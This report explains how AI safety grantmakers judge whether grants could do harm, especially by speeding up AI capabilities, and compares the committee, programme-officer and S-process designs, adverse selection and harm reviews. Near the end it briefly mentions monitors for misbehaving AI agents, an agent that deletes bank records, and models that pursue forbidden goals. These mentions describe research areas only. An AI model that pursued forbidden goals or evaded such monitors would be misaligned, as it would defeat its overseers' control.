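# How AI safety funders screen grant applicants for harm, including faster AI capabilities

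## What it means for an AI safety grant to do harm

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, whether because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Much of this work depends on grants from foundations, pooled funds, private donors and a few governments, which pay for technical research, policy institutes, training courses and advocacy. Grantmakers have to judge both whether a project is likely to work and whether it could leave the world worse off than if nobody had funded it. The most obvious worry is that a grant meant for safety will speed up the development of advanced AI.

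That worry cost the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants mostly for AI safety, a large donation in 2023. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, had written a post asking the public for money (Linch, 2023). A reader replied that he would have wired the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day if he had not feared that AI safety is really a front for advancing AI capabilities. He thought the theory was "at least kind of true" and pointed to people in the post with ties to the AI company Anthropic. Zhang, speaking only for himself, answered that he could not convince anyone that giving to the fund was definitely net positive, "because such a claim wouldn't be true".

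Zhang then gave the donor more reasons for concern. His colleagues were more optimistic than most of the site's readers about "prosaic" alignment, which tries to make today's kind of AI model behave as intended, and he expected this work to help capabilities more than other safety research does. Some of the fund's grantees went on to jobs at Anthropic or DeepMind. The fund had not tracked past harm well, and he could not have named its ten worst grants. His own warnings about applications had concerned interpersonal harm or professional integrity, and possibly never capabilities.

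Others at the fund disagreed about how far the donor was right. One evaluator thought it unlikely that AI safety is a front, but plausible that AI companies and people seeking influence had captured the field. Another argued that members of the community who had advanced capabilities had mostly done so deliberately, not as a by-product of safety research. He guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it perhaps ten times as much as research that affects it incidentally. If so, safety research should help safety much more than capabilities.

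### Failing and doing harm

EA Funds, the organization that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, distinguishes the risk that a grant has little or no effect from the risk that it is significantly harmful overall. Downside risk is the chance that a grant does harm, together with how large the harm would be. EA Funds' published risk profiles cover only the risk of little or no effect, and its grantmakers accept a good deal of that risk. When EA Funds announced a successor to the fund, it told donors to expect most grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest.

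A grant is net-negative if its harms outweigh its benefits, compared with not making it. Before making a grant, a funder can judge this only in expectation, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* illustrates the arithmetic with two bets, a 1% chance of winning $100,000 and a 50% chance of winning $2,000, each worth $1,000 on average. Harms count as negative values. Suppose a grant has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 60 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so it is net-negative in expectation even though it will probably help.

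A grant that was worth making can also turn out to be net-negative. Suppose another grant has a 30% chance of doing 50 units of good, a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm, and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 15 − 2 = 13, so a funder has good reason to make it despite the 10% chance of harm.

Real applications arrive without such numbers, and four ideas help to explain why the numbers are so hard to supply.

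Capabilities are what AI systems can do, such as writing a working computer program, not how safely or controllably they do it. Reliably declining to write a virus, for example, is a matter of safety.

A capability externality is progress in capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards those they prefer. Researchers worked on the technique to make models follow human wishes, but it also helped make the models commercially viable. Zhang called it the strongest candidate for harm from technical safety research.

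The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. One of the fund's managers guessed that its lack of money was sending more researchers to Anthropic. He knew people who were interviewing for capabilities jobs there because they could find no secure work closer to safety. Critics blamed the fund's grants for leading researchers to join AI companies, but if he was right, refusing those people grants had that effect.

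Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the overall effect of an action is good or bad. For example, a safety technique might prevent a minor AI accident, which seems good, but that accident might have been the warning that moved governments to act. Better data on how well the technique works would not settle which effect is larger.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications.

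The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its "S-process", several evaluators, called recommenders, assess the value of each applicant, and an algorithm divides the money. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes a round in which twelve recommenders took part, with $34.92 million to distribute. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the software, announced a new platform that opens the method to more funders. He expected Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others to provide $15 million to $25 million for the first round, and plans a round every three months.

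Smaller and newer projects have relied on other sources. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, and is now closing. Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and a new full-time team. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, a typical grant is between $10,000 and $150,000. Manifund runs an open platform where all grants are public and individual "regrantors" decide what to fund, sometimes within days.

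The UK government's AI Security Institute announced the first grants of its Alignment Project in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project has £27 million from public bodies, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants competed for the 60 grants. The institute first assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. The chance of harm was not one of these criteria, although the experts who reviewed the 101 shortlisted proposals may have considered it.

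The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives the following estimates, many of them best guesses from public information. Some money appears twice because funders also give through one another. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected giving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
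| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | not known | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million |

On these figures, the average Coefficient grant was about $1.8 million and the average Manifund grant was about $26,000, so a screening mistake at Coefficient typically puts far more money at risk.

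Large-scale funding for AI safety is recent. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers charity, puts total giving to the field at around $9 million in 2017 and Coefficient Giving's alone at over $400 million in 2025, a figure Coefficient supplied privately. Coefficient's own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure for 2025, $351 million, perhaps because it covers only technical safety, security and field-building. It gives $168 million for 2024 and puts the likely total for 2026 at more than $1 billion. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than its published total for 2025.

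The number of people who can vet grants has not kept up. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that without the recruit, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A guide from 80,000 Hours makes the same case, but Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the guide's author, so the guide is hardly independent confirmation.

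One commenter, a former temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, objected that the fund's evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two on the job. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it is net-negative and should stop. Coefficient's grantmaker replied that some groups could use more money in net-positive ways but fall below Coefficient's bar, and that others were waiting for someone to examine them. In certain cases, though, the grantmaker knew specific things that counted against a group, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same decision. A funder that moves quickly can therefore support a project whose problems another funder already knows about.

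Donors are drawn to AI safety because it is important and neglected, but these features also make mistakes more harmful. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* explains that setbacks do more harm when the problem is more important, and that any one actor can influence a field's direction more when the field is neglected.

### How a grant can backfire

Grantmakers and their critics describe several ways a well-meant grant can do harm. Commenters on the 2023 appeal gave examples of most of them.

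- A grantee publishes a method, and companies use it to build stronger systems sooner. Besides human feedback, Zhang was somewhat worried about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to correct its own answers against written principles.
- People whom a grant has trained go to work on capabilities. Zhang favoured safety jobs at the large AI companies, though he thought the case for them far from robust, and he mostly opposed taking other jobs there.
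- Support for safety-minded founders produces another AI company. Zhang's leading example involved an introduction and not a grant: Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were concerned about safety and founded DeepMind, and the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became their first funder.
- Warnings about powerful AI draw attention to how powerful it could be. Some listeners come away wanting to build it.
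- Poor work or bad conduct damages the reputation of the field, or of one line of research. Dalton and Vollmer, in *How to avoid accidentally having a negative impact with your project*, point out that the first person to speak publicly about AI safety may shape how everyone else discusses it. If a better spokesperson would otherwise have come forward, the loss is large.
- A promising project displaces better work. Here the grant does more than fail, because it also takes up the time of researchers who would have been useful elsewhere.
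- A partial solution gives false reassurance. A company that believes its models are safer may push their capabilities further than it otherwise would have, and end up with less safety overall.

These are ways a grant could do harm, without measurements of how much harm they cause. The commenter who suggested several of them was writing off the top of his head, and he added that indirect benefits can be just as large and as hard to foresee. He still favoured funding alignment research that looks promising. He argued that without any such research, capabilities would almost surely outpace safety, so bringing dangerous AI forward somewhat need not make a disaster more likely.

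Zhang himself was more pessimistic. He doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could act with a high probability (tentatively, more than 60% or 70%) of doing net good. He thought the probability was even lower for people who do not expect the main extinction risks to arrive fairly soon, because they have to predict effects much further ahead. He based this on the argument that every plan depends on many assumptions, not on a count of good and bad grants. For instance, to justify a study of one flaw in one type of model, a funder must believe that the study will explain the flaw, that the explanation will help alignment more than capabilities, and that a company will build that type of model at scale.

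The figure is one person's rough estimate, and Zhang asked readers not to rely on it. He thought almost any figure from slightly above 50% to about 90% was defensible. The estimate also doesn't imply that grants are bad in expectation. When one reader objected that most effective altruists he knew were close to certain of doing good, another replied that they are probably confident that their work is positive in expectation, but much less confident of how it will turn out. Zhang's case for funding anyway depends on considering many grants together.

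Few grantmakers have publicly described the harm they think they did. Some told 80,000 Hours that they regret particular grants. They said some of these were mistakes caused by poor judgement or faulty research, and others were harmful. The harmful ones included advocacy that provoked a political backlash and low-quality research that discredited a promising approach. Neither example involves capabilities. The 80,000 Hours guide does not name or count the grants, so it cannot show how common such regrets are.

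## Where in the decision an objection about harm can stop a grant

An objection about harm can stop a grant only if it reaches someone with the power to refuse the grant before the money goes out. AI safety funders give that power to different people. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a committee scored each application and averaged the scores. At Coefficient Giving, a programme officer investigates and senior staff sign off. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, several recommenders each direct a share of the money without needing the others' agreement. A warning that ends an application at one funder may therefore have no effect at another.

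### A committee that averages its scores

The Long-Term Future Fund assigned each application to one of its managers, the principal investigator, who weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores. The fund made the grant if the average exceeded a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9.

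Because the scale ran below zero, a manager who thought a project harmful could score against it instead of only withholding support. This was close to a veto when few colleagues scored the application. If the investigator gave +4 and a colleague who expected the project to speed up capabilities gave −5, the average would be −0.5 and the application would fail. At a threshold of 2.9, four perfect scores are needed to outweigh a single −5, giving an average of 3.0.

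This only worked if a second manager looked at the application. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on top of other jobs. By the end of that period, a single manager evaluated most applications, with the fund's chair as the second reviewer. When only one person scored an application, averaging the scores did not check that person's judgment.

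When someone raised a concern, the investigator had to look into it. Linchuan Zhang gives examples in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). In one, a fellow manager passed on rumours about an applicant. Zhang made his own enquiries and found enough red flags about the person's integrity that he would not recommend the grant. In another, nobody at the fund knew the applicant's field, so Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that the supposedly new line of research was common. Objections could come from outside the committee, but only if a manager went looking for them. Managers also shied away from grants that exposed the charity housing the fund to legal or reputational risk.

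### A programme officer and the people who sign off

At Coefficient Giving, a single officer handles a grant from first contact to recommendation. 80,000 Hours, whose guide draws heavily on Coefficient's staff, says grantmakers have a lot of freedom to choose what to pursue, usually subject to approval from senior colleagues. The officer collects most of the evidence from applicants, who have reason to make themselves look good, so the officer also talks to people who have worked with them and to experts with no stake in the project.

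The officer then has to answer any objection in writing. A good write-up explains which assumptions the case depends on and how strong the evidence is, so the senior colleague can approve quickly or push back for the right reasons. Part of this work falls on the applicant, as Coefficient's published criteria for AI governance grants include whether applicants are aware of potential risks and can prioritize them.

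Three parties can stop a grant. The officer can drop the idea, and one grantmaker described his job as looking for whatever information would let him refuse fastest. The senior colleague can decline to sign. The donor can override both of them or rule out a whole category of grants, as Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funder, did when it stopped funding some of the areas Coefficient worked in.

On paper, this is the most cautious of the three designs, because everyone in the chain has to agree. But the senior colleague mostly knows what the officer has written down, so a harm that the officer missed or judged too minor to mention is unlikely to come up at the next stage. An outsider who wants to stop a grant has to find the right officer while the investigation is still open, and may not know there is one, because Coefficient finds most of its grants itself.

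### The S-process, where one supporter is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $9.6 million through the S-process in 2021. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and first-time recommender, was one of six people who made the decisions.

1. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder, chose the recommenders from a list of candidates. He wanted a variety of perspectives and left part of the selection to chance.
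2. The recommenders read through the applications and declared conflicts of interest. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but could not otherwise join the discussion or fund it.
3. For each applicant, each recommender entered three numbers. These were the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between them, meaning how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls.
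4. The recommenders compared notes in several long meetings. The software pointed out where they disagreed most, and they kept revising their numbers until the end of the last scheduled meeting.
5. The software then gave each recommender a virtual budget and had them take turns. On each turn, a recommender's next $1,000 went to the applicant where that recommender's numbers made it most valuable. One of the options was "hold", which kept the money for a later round.
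6. Tallinn and the other funders decided how large each recommender's budget was. The recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

Suppose one recommender values the first dollar to a project at 10, and that value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000, the most the recommender thinks the project could use. After $80,000, the next dollar is worth 6. If a dollar to the recommender's best alternative is also worth 6, the project gets about $80,000, in 80 turns of $1,000 each, even if nobody else supports it.

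The project still gets its $80,000 whether the other five find it dull or expect a disaster, because in either case they put in no money. Mowshowitz complained that the process hardly distinguished "this isn't that great" from "this is actively terrible", except where recommenders persuaded one another.

Some recommenders first wanted to fund several organizations that looked harmful to others, and many of these organizations received no money. In discussion, the recommenders also agreed to treat scientific and economic progress as good, with a discount for worries about AI, and to count anything that particularly advanced the development of artificial general intelligence as a serious harm. But a recommender who had heard every objection and still disagreed could go ahead with the grant.

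At the start of the round, recommenders had one formal power to object. If any of them disagreed with a grant, the fund would still make it but leave it off the public list. Mowshowitz would have felt bound to use this power against one organization, and against two more that came close to receiving money. But a recommender who did not use the power would appear to endorse the grant, so the recommenders voted unanimously to give it up. The fund could then publish its grants without any recommender appearing to approve of all of them.

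The remaining option was what Mowshowitz called the ultimatum, a last resort for extreme cases. He believed the group would have used it if one particular organization had been about to receive money, and possibly for one or two others, but he was not sure it would have worked.

A recommender could also covertly obstruct a grant they thought harmful by refusing to fund another project that both they and the grant's supporter liked. The supporter would then have to fund that project, and might run out of money before reaching the disputed grant. Mowshowitz found such moves tempting, particularly when someone else was about to fund something he thought harmful, but he resolved to report his views honestly and believed that the others did the same.

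### Negative numbers

Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative numbers and showing those numbers prominently to everyone else. Each of the other recommenders would decide how much weight to give a negative number, and would distinguish being persuaded by an argument from deferring to a colleague's conclusion. He did not suggest that a negative number should automatically cancel a grant.

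Under a simple average, negative values would let recommenders' objections outweigh another recommender's support. If one recommender values a project at 10 and five others value it at zero, the average is about 1.7. If the five each enter −50 instead, the average is −40. However, one recommender's 10 may not mean the same as another's. Mowshowitz thought that each person's numbers were mostly meaningful as a ranking, and that letting them count against other people's choices would tempt recommenders to exaggerate. For example, a recommender who wanted to block a project could enter −1,000.

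The fund does not seem to have adopted the idea. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz, who had by then taken part in four rounds, wrote that the core process had stayed the same since 2021 apart from a preliminary round of evaluation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes functions for the value of extra money to each applicant and does not mention values below zero. This evidence is indirect, since the software could allow negative values without the announcement mentioning them.

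The fund has made two changes that affect objectors. Tallinn can now adjust the final amounts, so a recommender who fears a grant can appeal to him. Part of the money also follows a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages every recommender's function with equal influence, so a lack of enthusiasm from most recommenders counts against a project. In 2025 the fund allocated $3.58 million of $34.33 million this way, about a tenth. The rest still followed individual recommenders' preferences.

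In that round, for example, AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, received a recommendation of $200,000, all of it from one group of three recommenders. The allocations from two other groups and from the average were zero. Those zeros may reflect opposition, indifference, or an expectation that somebody else would pay, and the published figures look the same in each case.

Some money also goes out before the recommenders have finished. The fund's "speculation grantors" can approve smaller sums quickly, and an applicant normally needs one of these grants to be sure of a full evaluation. In 2025, these early grants exceeded the eventual recommendations by $590,000 in total. The Secure AI Project, for instance, had been awarded $520,000, but the recommenders settled on $383,000. The lower figure does not mean they thought the extra money harmful, but an objection at that stage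 would have come too late to stop it.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka's platform keeps the basic method. Evaluators and funders each submit an order of priority for the projects. Money goes to the first project until another becomes an equally good use of it, and so on until the money runs out. The announcement does not mention negative values, and it is hard to see where one would fit, because an evaluator or funder who objects to a project can do no more than leave it out of the ranking.

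Habryka ruled out vetoes on principle. According to *Lightcone Commons*, the platform provides "no mechanism for evaluators or funders to block grants by other funders". He expects participants to disagree strongly, and thinks the world will be better if they can still criticize one another's plans and share the cost of whatever they both like. His nonprofit and company, which handle payments for funders who want the help, may refuse to handle a particular grant, but the funder can then send the money directly.

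Because of how funders share costs, one funder's refusal achieves little if another still wants the project. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $6 million to give, another has $2 million, and both want a project to receive $100,000. They pay $75,000 and $25,000. If the smaller funder decides that the project is dangerous and withdraws, the larger one pays the full $100,000. The smaller funder saves $25,000, and the larger one has $25,000 less for the lowest-ranked projects on its list.

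A funder can also give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants. The funder can review each grant personally, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out unreviewed. If the next full round supports the same project, the individual gets the money back. This discourages grants that nobody else values, but someone who funds a harmful project loses no more of the budget than someone who funds a useless one.

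The platform makes objections easier to hear, because funders and evaluators can see one another's priorities by default and most discussion is visible to everyone taking part. A foundation can also keep its own internal rules. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund is sending most of its remaining money through the first round, and its managers will still decide among themselves where that money goes, but they will not be able to give a −5 to another funder's grant.

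### The unilateralist's curse

Mowshowitz and Habryka both knew the standard argument against letting any one person go ahead, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg set out in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. They imagined several people who all want to do good and could each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value with some error. If people act whenever their own estimate is positive, the decision falls to whoever overestimates the value most. Harmful actions then happen too often, even though nobody is careless or selfish.

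If a project's true value is −1 and each judge's estimate equals that value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, a judge will favour the project when the error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With six independent judges, the chance that all six reject it is 0.84 to the sixth power, or about 35%, so at least one funds it about 65% of the time. If two of the six must agree to fund it, the chance of funding falls to about 24%.

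| Rule | Chance of funding a project worth −1 | Chance of funding a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of six can fund it | 65% | almost 100% |
| Two of six must agree | 24% | 99.9% |
| Four of six must agree | under 1% | 95% |

In the right-hand column, the stricter rules appear to have almost no downside, because the example assumes that judges are right on average. But a good, unusual project, worth +1, might look bad to most people who know the field, so that their estimates cluster around −1. It would then have the same chance of funding as the harmful project in the table, 65% if one supporter is enough but only 24% if two must agree. The judges cannot tell the two kinds of project apart, so any rule that stops one will stop the other just as often.

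The curse is also worse when there is more money relative to the number of good projects. A recommender with a limited budget has to think a project is better than the alternatives, which is a higher bar than being better than nothing. Raising the bar from zero to +1 cuts the chance that at least one of six judges funds the project worth −1 from 65% to about 13%. In 2021 the recommenders had more money than they could find good uses for, and Mowshowitz thought that beating "do nothing" was mostly sufficient. By 2026 he would have been happy for his choices to get far more money than the round had available. If new donors bring in money faster than good projects appear, the bar will drop again.

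The calculation assumes that the judges decide independently, but real recommenders discuss applications, which can correct the errors of an over-optimistic judge. They may also rely on the same informants, in which case six opinions provide less information than six independent ones would. One recommender told the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that the judgement on its application came mainly from people in Washington. Coefficient's chain of approval has a similar weakness. If an officer and a senior colleague judged independently, the project worth −1 would get past both only 2.5% of the time. When the colleague relies on the officer's write-up, the figure must be between 2.5% and 16%.

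Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give weight to the views of the others who could act, and sometimes hold back despite their own judgement. Mowshowitz once did this when he removed a remark from a post because others thought it drew attention to something it shouldn't, although he disagreed. But he also thinks that society is biased against action and too ready to forbid things. He complained that the S-process went to the opposite extreme, and that a group could easily fund something most of its members thought very harmful.

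### Projects that other funders have turned down

The same problem arises between funders. An applicant whom one funder rejects can apply to others, and needs only one to accept. The projects still looking for money therefore include many that other funders turned down for good reasons, an effect known as adverse selection.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 applications, 10 would be net-negative in expectation. The first funder screens well, supporting 60 of the 90 others and only one of the 10. The second funder then sees the remaining 30 reasonable projects and nine harmful ones. The share of harmful projects has risen from 10% to 23%, and the second funder can't tell this from the applications.

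Zhang's examples are real cases, with some details changed to protect the applicants, and other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects. One application was full of fashionable terms and came with endorsements from members of the community. After reading it closely and discussing it, Zhang and his colleagues could not tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. In another case, Zhang asked a different funder why it had turned the applicant down, and heard serious doubts about the project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could be damaging.

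Some donors had used the Long-Term Future Fund as a reason to skip their own checks. They told one of its managers that they had funded projects because they were confident the fund would and they could do it faster, but in several cases the fund had already rejected the project.

Grantmakers can also be too cautious. Zhang noticed a few minor warning signs about one applicant and began to investigate, but another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. When Zhang followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He chose his examples for their relevance to downside risk, so they can't be used to estimate how common such false alarms are or how often rejected projects go on to do harm. He wrote that the usual reason for rejection was that the expected results did not justify the cost.

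A new funder could protect itself by asking earlier ones what they know, but Zhang found that funders often don't think to ask. He also gave reasons for not publishing explanations. Some of the information is private, and writing it up takes time and can start quarrels. Applicants might stay away if they feared a rejection would be held against them later. A public verdict could also lead other funders to copy a highly subjective judgement.

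Rejected applicants often learn little that they could pass on to other funders. When the Long-Term Future Fund rejected the Center for AI Policy in March 2024, it sent a standard letter saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Longview Philanthropy told the group it was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities. Coefficient was more specific, citing doubts about the group's political skills and lobbying record. None of the three letters mentioned a risk of harm, so a later funder reading them could not have told whether anyone had considered one.

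Recommenders in the S-process face this problem with less background knowledge than full-time grantmakers. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in that year's round, complains that nobody is responsible for tracking applicants from year to year, that recommenders lack information professional funders have, and that the fund may not be set up to deal with adverse selection. Recommenders had an hour to glance at between 150 and 200 applications and rate their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. The organization that runs the fund replied that recommenders divided up the deeper investigations and had to form opinions on only 50 proposals. Even if they spent all of the official 30 hours on those 50, each would get only 36 minutes. The critic still thought the fund was substantially net-positive, leaving aside whether it crowds out something better.

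Lightcone Commons could make it easier for funders to share warnings. It has imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, and evaluators in later rounds will be able to see earlier comments that the commenters chose to share widely, so funders would no longer have to pass on warnings by private message. But if everyone reads the first evaluator's verdict, a mistaken rejection may spread as easily as a justified one, which was Zhang's worry, and having several independent funders becomes less of an advantage.

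In reply to Zhang, one of the people behind Manifund said he or she did not think adverse selection deserved much effort, comparing AI safety funding to early start-up investing, where one enormous success makes up for 99 failures and the real mistake is to miss it. Another reader pointed out that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do damage well beyond its cost.

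The reply from Manifund's side gave a numerical example. If 100 projects include one worth +1,000, four worth −100 and 95 worth roughly nothing, funding them all yields +600, and it would be foolish to risk losing the big success by screening too hard. If they instead include two worth +1,000 and three worth −1,000, the total is −1,000, and careful screening matters a great deal. The case for light screening depends on the writer's intuition that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, and he had no data on this.

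### Conditions, partial funding and monitoring

According to 80,000 Hours, a funder with doubts can also pay for only part of an organization's work, promise more money once it reaches certain milestones, or back the team to do a separate project. Its guide gives a composite example of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff. The applicant has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with their current team. A grantmaker has to decide whether the old behaviour still counts against the proposal and, if the grant goes ahead, how to monitor the situation.

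A funder can learn from regular conversations with a grantee, which may take place once a year or every other week, that a manager is mistreating people, and can then decline to renew the grant. These conversations help much less with a technique that speeds up AI capabilities, because the funder cannot take back a method once the grantee has published it. Restricting a grant to part of an organization's work can also fail, because if the organization was going to pay for that part anyway, the grant frees up its other money for the work the funder wanted to avoid.

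To attach conditions to a grant, a funder also has to stay in touch with the grantee. Coefficient's officers can do this, though closely supervising one grant leaves them less time to make others. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund said in 2020 that their light process suited small grants but could not hold large organizations to account. The S-process is even less suited to supervision, and the critic from the 2026 round listed the inability to steer grantees among its faults. A recommender can easily reduce the amount of a grant but cannot prevent a colleague from making up the difference.

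After a regrantor chooses a project, Manifund's one remaining check is staff approval, which is required before the money goes out and is mainly meant to confirm that the grant is legal and charitable. Because proposals are public, outsiders have a chance to see a grant before it is paid and to send the staff their objections.

Grantmakers can impose conditions without meaning to. Applicants may go to great lengths to please a funder, so if a grant officer wonders aloud whether a result should stay private, the applicant may treat this as an instruction. A passing suggestion gets none of the scrutiny that a written condition would.

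### A harm review as a condition of funding

Stanford University has tried a more formal arrangement, in which a panel considers harm separately from merit and researchers cannot receive their money until they have dealt with its concerns. The panel looked at risks to society, whereas university ethics boards usually look only at risks to the people who take part in a study. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, described the panel's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at the university.

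Researchers submitted a short statement with their proposal, describing what could go wrong for society or for particular groups and what they would do about it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes, and the exchange continued until the panel was satisfied. Applicants therefore had to answer objections before they received the money. Enthusiasm about the project's benefits could not simply outweigh a concern, as it can when scores are averaged.

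The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in planning the research, misuse of the results, and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who answered said the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, so it does not seem to have been much of a burden.

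The evaluation did not measure whether the projects went on to do less harm. It had no comparison group of similar projects without a review, and the 58% is self-reported by researchers. Speeding up AI capabilities, the harm that AI safety funders worry about most, was not among the panel's most common concerns, so the panel's record is little evidence of how such a review would handle that harm.

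## Judging whether research will speed up AI capabilities

Safety research can speed up AI capabilities in at least four ways, and one project can do so in several of them at once.

It may produce a method that makes models more useful, as training on human feedback did.

Insights into how models work can help people design new ones. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues built a new kind of language model meant to handle long texts with less computation. They chose some of its features using interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic had found small circuits, called induction heads, that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The Anthropic researchers wanted to understand existing models, but their work also gave designers a list of abilities that a rival design would need.

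Safety teams also share tools and data that can help companies build more capable AI. For example, testing whether a monitor can catch a misbehaving AI agent requires realistic tasks for the agent to do. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for grant applicants by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), requires the tasks in one kind of monitoring test to resemble economically valuable work. This makes the test more informative, but it also makes the tasks useful to companies for training agents to do that work.

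Finally, safety research can remove an obstacle to deployment. Suppose a bank won't use an AI agent because it occasionally deletes records, and researchers then build a monitor that catches these mistakes. The bank buys the agent, and the developer spends the revenue on a larger model. No benchmark would show this effect, because the agent is no more capable than before. The effect is also hard to hold against the researchers, since the project's purpose was to make the agent safe enough to use.

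### What funders have written down

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) partly addressed this problem in a $20 million programme run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excludes proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks. This rule would have excluded a team that planned to make a medical model safer only by making it more accurate.

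The clause rules out projects that try to improve safety by raising capabilities. A project that aims directly at safety could still qualify even if it also raised capabilities a great deal, although *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, which announced the programme, said the clause ruled out work with high capabilities externalities. Training on human feedback arguably would have qualified, since its inventors wanted models to do what people intend. NSF also required sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation, but did not ask in any of them for an estimate of how much the work would raise capabilities. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the call is now archived.

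The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, has a more explicit test. One of the five criteria in its *Assessment Criteria* is whether a project might do harm, "such as contributing to development of more dangerous systems", and whether the applicants manage that risk properly. Another is how likely very similar work is to happen soon anyway. Commercial value counts against a proposal on that criterion because, according to the foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), research aimed at profitable results or patents can usually attract other money.

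The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund differential progress, which means favouring abilities that improve welfare in a wide range of settings over "dual-use" abilities that are just as useful for manipulation. Understanding other agents, for example, helps an AI system cooperate with them, but also helps it deceive them. The ability to make a binding commitment helps a system keep a bargain, but also makes its threats more credible.

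In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and a British research agency in a call for work on large groups of interacting AI agents. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists among its considerations whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. The published list does not include whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems, although each funder can add its own considerations.

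Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Neither the request nor its guide to the research areas has a general criterion on speeding up capabilities, but a few areas have rules that would exclude some of the projects such a criterion would. For example, Open Philanthropy wanted studies of cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, and excluded cases where it only makes a mistake. It expected developers to fix mistakes anyway as they made their models more capable. For research on getting models to do more of their reasoning in readable text, it wanted proposals that went further than companies already had reason to go.

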